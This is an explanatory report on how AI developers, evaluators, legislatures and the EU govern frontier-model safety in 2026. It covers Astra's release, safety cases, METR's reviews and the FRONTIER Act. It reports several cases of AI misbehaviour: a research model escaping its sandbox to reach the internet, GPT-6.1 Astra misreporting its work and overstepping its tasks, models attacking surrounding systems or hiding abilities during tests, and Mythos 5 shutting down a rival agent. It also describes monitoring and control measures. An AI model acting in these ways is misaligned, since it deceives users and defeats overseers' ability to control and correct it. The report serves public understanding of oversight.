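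A strict reading of the rule would have required a complete halt. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, and that the rule allows work to continue once the standards exist. Both answers are fair readings of the text, so OpenAI could decide for itself whether the rule applied.

The company did slow some of its work after the July break-in. It stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let them resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also extended its automated monitoring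 to some training runs and tests with tool use that it had previously missed. Staff were to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

OpenAI announced in the same post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the revision to Astra nearing the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

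The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical definition, still in its 2025 wording, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. As evidence for the safeguards, OpenAI reported two main comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

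| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, in simulated tests without the usual safeguards | 56% | 0% |

Both are large improvements. But 8.5% of the disguised requests still got past the model's own refusals, and outsiders could not tell from that figure how many of those the other layers of protection would stop. OpenAI also did not state in the post how many simulated tests it had run. If it ran 100, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on how often Astra would attack surrounding systems in such a test. OpenAI also reduced the risk by initially limiting the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which neither percentage takes into account.

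OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Britain's AI Security Institute has since supported the Critical rating. On 1 December, the institute reported that, with safeguards off, the model had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

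### The model that OpenAI held back

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got past the barriers meant to keep it off the internet and gained limited access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. By then OpenAI had been strengthening its containment for about two months.

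On 28 September, during that halt, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said this decision was separate from the halt. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

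GPT-6.1 Astra failed by comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. This is also a form of marginal risk, but here the baseline favoured caution, because a company that never accepts a model worse than its last one cannot get worse on the qualities it measures. The comparison does not show that GPT-6 Astra was honest enough.

The decision may not have been purely about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his AI newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed it to the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that misreports its work. Mowshowitz still welcomed the decision and the company's openness about it.

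OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a process with three stages. A model starts in sealed research environments with no live internet access, moves to use by employees, and may then be released to the public. It needs a safety review before each move. These reviews resemble the two permissions a drug needs from the FDA, except that OpenAI gives the permission to itself. The company will also require written safety evidence before training runs continue. Under guidelines it published in September, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all approve a run.

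The November post makes the advisers' role less clear. In 2025 OpenAI made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether the safeguards for each covered release were sufficient. In November it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. Taken literally, this makes the review optional, though the wording could just be loose.

### Could outsiders have known the standard?

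| 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Test it applied | What outsiders could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Run hacking tests with reduced safeguards | Measure the models' full abilities | That test models rarely refuse, but not how well OpenAI contained them |
| 7 August | Pause part of the work on Astra | Critical level not ruled out; new security controls | The definition of Critical, but not the new controls |
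| 1 September | Approve Astra for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The phrase, but no pass mark |
| 20 September | Halt training and testing for 11 days | A model had reached the internet | That an alarm could pause one activity, but not what would stop them all |
| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and overreach than GPT-6 Astra | That OpenAI tested for such behaviour, but no minimum score |

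OpenAI's published rules in early August implied that Astra would need stronger safeguards. But OpenAI did not describe what safeguards for a Critical model had to achieve until the post that declared Astra's sufficient, so readers of the rules could not have predicted whether the company would release Astra in September.

OpenAI published the Critical rating before release, admitted gaps in its monitoring, and explained why it had withheld a model the public had never seen. Outsiders could follow most of its decisions afterwards, but they had no fixed standard for judging them.

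A company can set minimum standards in advance and still hold back a model that meets them. OpenAI could, for example, have published before September the lowest refusal rate it would accept from a Critical model, and kept the right to withhold the model for any other reason. One argument for this discretion is that GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults were deception and overreach, for which OpenAI had no capability threshold, so a company that followed only its published thresholds might have released it.

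## What makes the case for a model's safety convincing, and who checks it?

A developer can use a safety case to explain why it considers a model safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state how little risk the system has to pose. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, show that the system meets the objectives. The evidence, such as test results, has to support each claim. The scope describes the setting in which the case holds, including who can use the system and which safeguards are on.

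Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. A list of good practices will not persuade them, because a company can run the best available tests and discover that its model is dangerous.

### A small safety case, and where it could break

Suppose a company wants to show that its model cannot give a novice serious help with making a dangerous virus. It defines serious help as raising a novice's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, compared with using a search engine. The case covers the current version of the model, used through the company's website, for the next six months.

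| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A novice has to get past 20 difficult steps | Interviews with a dozen virologists | There is an easier route that none of them thought of |
| The model gives poor advice on those steps | It answers 20% of 400 laboratory questions correctly, compared with 60% for specialists | Good advice on two or three steps may be enough |
| Novices do hardly any better with the model | In a trial with a harmless virus, 6 of 60 people succeeded with the model and 5 of 60 without it | The trial is too small |
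| The tests drew out everything the model can do | Testers removed its refusals and prompted it in many ways | The model recognised the tests and did badly on purpose |

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect from the model, even though the success rates were close, at 10% with the model and 8.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with the model to 12 points better, so the model might have more than doubled a novice's chance of success. At the same success rates, the company would need nearly 600 people in each group to rule out a 5-point increase.

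The case also needs all four claims to be true. If the company is 90% sure of each one, and its doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. More laboratory questions would strengthen the second claim but not the first. The fourth claim affects the second and third, since a model that hides its ability would make both sets of results unreliable. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

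The case would lapse if someone stole the model's weights or if the company gave the model new tools. Buhl and colleagues' own sketch of a case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, plus up to 10% more training computation. The developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds those limits.

Their sketch sets a stricter objective than the virus example, a chance below 1 in 10 million a year that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and an argument would have to be extraordinarily reliable to support it. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a case is sound, and that a sound case means a risk of exactly 1 in 10 million. If the case is unsound, the reviewer puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

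0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), and it applies to any calculation of a very rare disaster.

### Windscale and Piper Alpha

British regulators came to rely on safety cases because checking equipment against fixed rules had not prevented some serious accidents. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Two years later Parliament passed a law requiring commercial operators to hold a licence. Operators must now justify a plant's safety in writing at every stage from design to demolition, and inspectors question their reasoning.

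The offshore oil industry changed after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Workers on the North Sea platform had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance that day, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas escaped and exploded, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the pipelines that fed the fire. The main faults were in how the crews passed on information and how the platforms worked together, and no rule about the strength of a valve would have caught them.

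Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for each installation. He also recommended moving safety inspection from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for encouraging oil production, to HSE. Under regulations made in 1992, an installation could not operate unless HSE had accepted its safety case. The regulator therefore had no commercial interest in the decision and could reject a case.

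### The Nimrod, and the trouble with arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that was meant to identify such dangers in the aircraft.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident for the government, reported in 2009 that BAE Systems had handed over the work with 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and the job became a paperwork exercise. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work when it should not have.

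In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Leveson attributed failures like this to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe by searching for ways it could cause harm.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people operating the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming the aircraft was safe. Defenders of safety cases add that bias affects every method of assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. Assurance 2.0 moves partway towards Leveson's position by requiring writers to record the doubts that could defeat each claim.

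These replies are sound, but they depend on a capable critic who wants to find faults. The Nimrod's safety case had an official reviewer, yet the aircraft flew with the case unfinished. There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues cite research in which practitioners mostly considered them effective, but most people who wrote a poor case presumably thought it was good too.

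### What OpenAI asks for

In November 2026, OpenAI said safety cases were among the processes it had introduced since the Hugging Face break-in. The guidelines it published in September for reinforcement learning training runs have three parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

- **Training.** Staff should clean the training data and penalise models that cheat to earn rewards. They should measure how often a model recognises a test and set levels that block further progress. The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions.
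- **Containment.** Staff should repeatedly have models from the training run attack the sandbox and the systems around it, then close any gaps. They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect harmful actions, call a member of staff and pause the run automatically.

These guidelines do not cover use by employees or customers. They are mostly a list of practices, so a training run could follow all of them and still produce a dangerous model. A safety case would also need an argument that the practices together keep the risk below a stated level. OpenAI itself describes the guidelines as early.

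Unlike the Nimrod's managers, OpenAI has linked its safety cases to a system that can stop the work they cover. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes this system, Control Room, which tracks OpenAI's research jobs. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job receives an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor triggers a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output.

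This makes it hard for a researcher to skip the safety case, but Control Room cannot judge whether the case is good. The people who approve it still have to do that, and they work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the September proposals would be enough but thought that implementing them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position.

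### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company used internally. One of the report's three subjects was misalignment, the danger that a model would act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

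The argument resembles a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims, which fall into three groups.

- **The models could not do much harm unnoticed.** Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out harmful acts without anyone detecting them.
- **The models are probably not badly misaligned.** Anthropic expects little harm from the faults it knows about, from deliberate tampering, or from hidden faults that appear only in certain situations. It considers a severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely".
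- **Safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe.** Anthropic thinks they are likely to work against the known and situation-dependent faults, but only "somewhat likely" to work against a hidden fault that is present everywhere.

The remaining claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

To rule out a hidden fault that is present everywhere, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a fault before any checks, and three checks, each of which would miss it half the time but never raise a false alarm, all find nothing. If the checks are independent, the chance falls to about 1.4%. If they share one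 blind spot, so that they all miss the fault or all find it, the chance falls only to about 5.3%.

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would create such a blind spot. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its argument and concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the argument is about whether it can be trusted.

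### METR accepts the rating but not the evidence

METR, the nonprofit that also investigated OpenAI's July break-in, reviewed the misalignment argument and published its findings on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as fairly lightweight. The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains more than the public one, but did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. METR did make small changes to the wording and method after hearing the company's comments.

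METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards were sufficient or that training had given the models good intentions. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

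Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of the report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

METR agreed with the rating because it thought the models were not capable enough to do serious harm. That argument weakens with each improvement, and the company will then need the evidence about intentions and safeguards that METR found inadequate. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had rated the risk only for the models it had at the time, and that METR thought the rating correct. But if Anthropic's methods might have missed a higher risk, a low result from them is weak evidence, and the agreement rests mostly on METR's own view of what the models could do.

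METR had already made a similar criticism of the February report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### More access, less to publish

Anthropic changed the terms before METR's next assessment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a METR team had started to receive access like that of employees. A Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that six METR staff got company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrow redactions,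 which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

The first large test of closer access came on 5 November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

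The public could therefore read the full review based on one document, but only part of the review based on 11 weeks inside the company. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Speeding them up is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each concern influenced the decision. However, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

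On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came nearly four months after 15 July. METR was reviewing models already in use, whereas an oil company in the North Sea has to wait for HSE to accept its safety case.

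### An auditor, a nonprofit or a government

Outside reviewers differ in what they can see, whom they depend on and what they can stop.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm, such as Accenture's AI business Faculty | Whatever the contract allows | The developer chooses the firm and is normally its paying client | None |
| Nonprofit, such as METR or SecureBio | From one chapter of a report to access like an employee's | The developer chooses the reviewer and can end the arrangement | None, but it can publish criticism if the terms allow |
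| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Early versions of models, mostly by voluntary agreement | Public money, but ministers set its priorities | None of its own, though its government may have other powers |

Anthropic's tiers of access also determine what a reviewer may publish. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio works on these terms and reviews the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations continued.

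A commercial auditor depends on payment from the companies it audits, which can bias its judgment. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and forbidding them to sell many other services to the companies they audit. AI auditors have no comparable national supervisor. Still, a large commercial firm can hire enough staff to inspect many companies, which may be hard for a small nonprofit.

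A nonprofit can depend on a company without taking its money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

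Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which removed the veto and so dealt with part of the complaint. The charge about social ties is harder to weigh. METR called the company's evidence "far from adequate", which a reviewer too friendly to criticise would hardly have done, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in both of its reviews of the August report. The people best able to test frontier models are few and many of them know one another, so barring everyone with a friend at an AI company would leave fewer competent reviewers.

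Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks, but Mother Jones judged the arrangement far less independent than bank examination. That criticism still holds. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them home, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its conduct. METR's only sanctions are to publish its findings or to leave and say why.

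Government institutes do not depend on a company's fees, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that no private evaluator has. But they mostly have no legal right to access developers' models. *Thinking Outside the Box* (aicentral) describes a US review in which developers voluntarily give federal evaluators up to 30 days with a model before release. Political priorities can also narrow what an institute looks for, as when ministers removed bias from the British institute's remit.

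A developer could reduce the weakness of each kind of reviewer by using several kinds, provided they did not all depend on its permission. METR has also tried comparing companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their own organisations. A reviewer who has seen four companies can tell when one is unusually careless, but all four had to agree to take part.

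### A standards body run by the companies

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. OpenAI has said it will build voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support", while also asking Congress for mandatory rules.

Common standards could hold every developer to the same fixed baseline for risk, which no single company can do. Reviewers could also compare safety cases that used the same definitions and tests. The companies know more about frontier models than any legislature does, and they can agree on a standard faster than Congress can pass a law.

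Three developers setting risk limits together would still be judging their own models, so Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about single developers setting their own limits would apply equally to them. They could choose tests that their models already pass, or demand paperwork that smaller competitors cannot afford. Outsiders on the board and published test results would reduce these dangers, but because the body is voluntary, the companies could still leave if they disliked its decisions.

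American nuclear companies founded a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams of experienced engineers inspect and grade each plant. The companies took part because another meltdown anywhere would have threatened all of them. INPO keeps its findings confidential, which encourages frankness, but the industry's insurer considers its grades when setting premiums.

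INPO also had the NRC's backing. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner's top executives had left within about a year. AI companies have a similar reason to police one another, since one developer's disaster could bring strict rules on all of them, but SAFA would need a regulator able to act when a member ignored it.

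## Which governments and courts can overrule an AI company on safety?

In the United States and the European Union, a developer does not need official permission to release a frontier model. Governments there can demand information and impose fines, and the EU can also make a developer withdraw a model. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed.

| Body or text | Standard | Before or after harm? | Can it stop a system? |
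|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, under an order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Before release, if the developer agrees | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies should have four layers of controls | Both | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The company's own published safety framework | Mostly before, with reports afterwards | No, but they can bring fines |
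| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Before | Yes, for limited periods |
| European Commission | Risk that the company, and then the Commission, judges acceptable | Both | Yes, in the EU market |
| Courts hearing claims for damages | Reasonable care, or a product without defects | After | Rarely |

### Voluntary measures in Washington

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Federal agencies design a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer may then give the government up to 30 days'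 access to a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

Trump had refused to sign a nearly identical order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would stifle innovation. That draft gave the government 90 days, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm questions whether the arrangement will stay voluntary, since officials could use the review to win concessions. Because the threshold is secret, officials could also widen or narrow it without telling the public. They have other ways to apply pressure, such as restricting access to Claude Fable 5, which they did in the same month. The order's test covers only hacking, so a model that deceived its users might never come near the threshold.

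On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of oversight each company should have: internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

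Eastland reports that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding", and that it leaves room for Congress to write the measures into law later. The auditor would assess whether a company's controls work, but nobody would have to assess whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The accord does mark a change of attitude in the White House, since David Sacks, who attended the signing lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Public promises can acquire some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, but a document about what companies "should" do commits them to very little.

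### Three states that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It covers disasters of the same size as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does, and counts serious injuries as well as deaths, according to the text on CounselStack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

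None of these laws lets an official block a model. A developer chooses its own thresholds and breaks the law by ignoring or misdescribing them. It can therefore make an undefined promise, such as OpenAI's to keep risk "acceptable". New York came closest to a stricter rule. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a replacement modelled on California's law.

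The fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers the law covers, those with more than $500 million a year. The laws may do more by giving regulators and journalists written promises they can check. OpenAI supports all three laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), concedes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules".

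In December 2025 President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress does have that authority, and the main federal bill on frontier AI would use it.

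### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Unlike the state laws, the bill defines how much protection is enough. A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of each.

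Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing an attack that kills several hundred people and does $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the model easily passes the bill's test. Yet 2% a year is a hundred times HSE's limit for industrial accidents with 50 or more deaths. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of an attack would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but the test does not clearly require it, because the model passes without it. The Commerce Department could close this gap when it writes the detailed regulations.

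The largest developers could not apply the test by themselves. The bill covers them if, over three years, they have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses verifiers. Each has to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and opens its unredacted records, staff and systems to it.
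3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, naming weaknesses and corrections.
4. The developer replies within 14 days, and the verifier has a week to judge whether the planned corrections are adequate.
5. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it.
6. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

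The assessments include a company's internal use of its models, so they could have covered the July tests. A verifier would also have a legal right to the access that METR has only by agreement. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, since methods change quickly.

The developer would still choose its verifier. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill makes them accountable mainly through their licences. It protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on the work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim, but this protection means a careless verifier would owe the victims nothing.

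### A power to suspend a model

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

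The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" and gives no probability, so the Secretary would have wide discretion. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can act without that official's agreement. If a verifier makes a referral, the Secretary must consider issuing an order but does not have to issue one.

A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, with higher penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the Act, came mainly from an unreleased model under test, so the Act would probably not have applied to it.

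### After the midterm elections

In a statement on Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" while noting flaws. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The most disputed part of the bill, aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

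In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in late November House Republicans still hoped to pass their AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Trahan has less reason to hurry. On 19 November she published an outline that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead alone.

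Technology companies want one national rulebook to avoid facing different rules in each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether a federal minimum would leave the current patchwork of state rules in place. A federal minimum could do that, but states that had already agreed on common rules would have less reason to add their own.

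Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators to pass a law he opposed.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, falls into this category. Developers have to assess and reduce the risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

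Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and ask for access, including to source code. Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest power. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

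Most large developers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires each company to define in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The company has to set measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead with the model.

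The Code therefore lets the developer set the limit first, as the rules for high-risk systems do. Here, though, a public authority with its own evaluators can then reject the result. The Commission can act before harm occurs, but it normally needs evidence from an evaluation before it can demand changes on safety grounds.

### The first European investigations

The Commission has not yet tested these powers. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that broke out of tests in the summer and received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026)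 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market, but it also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

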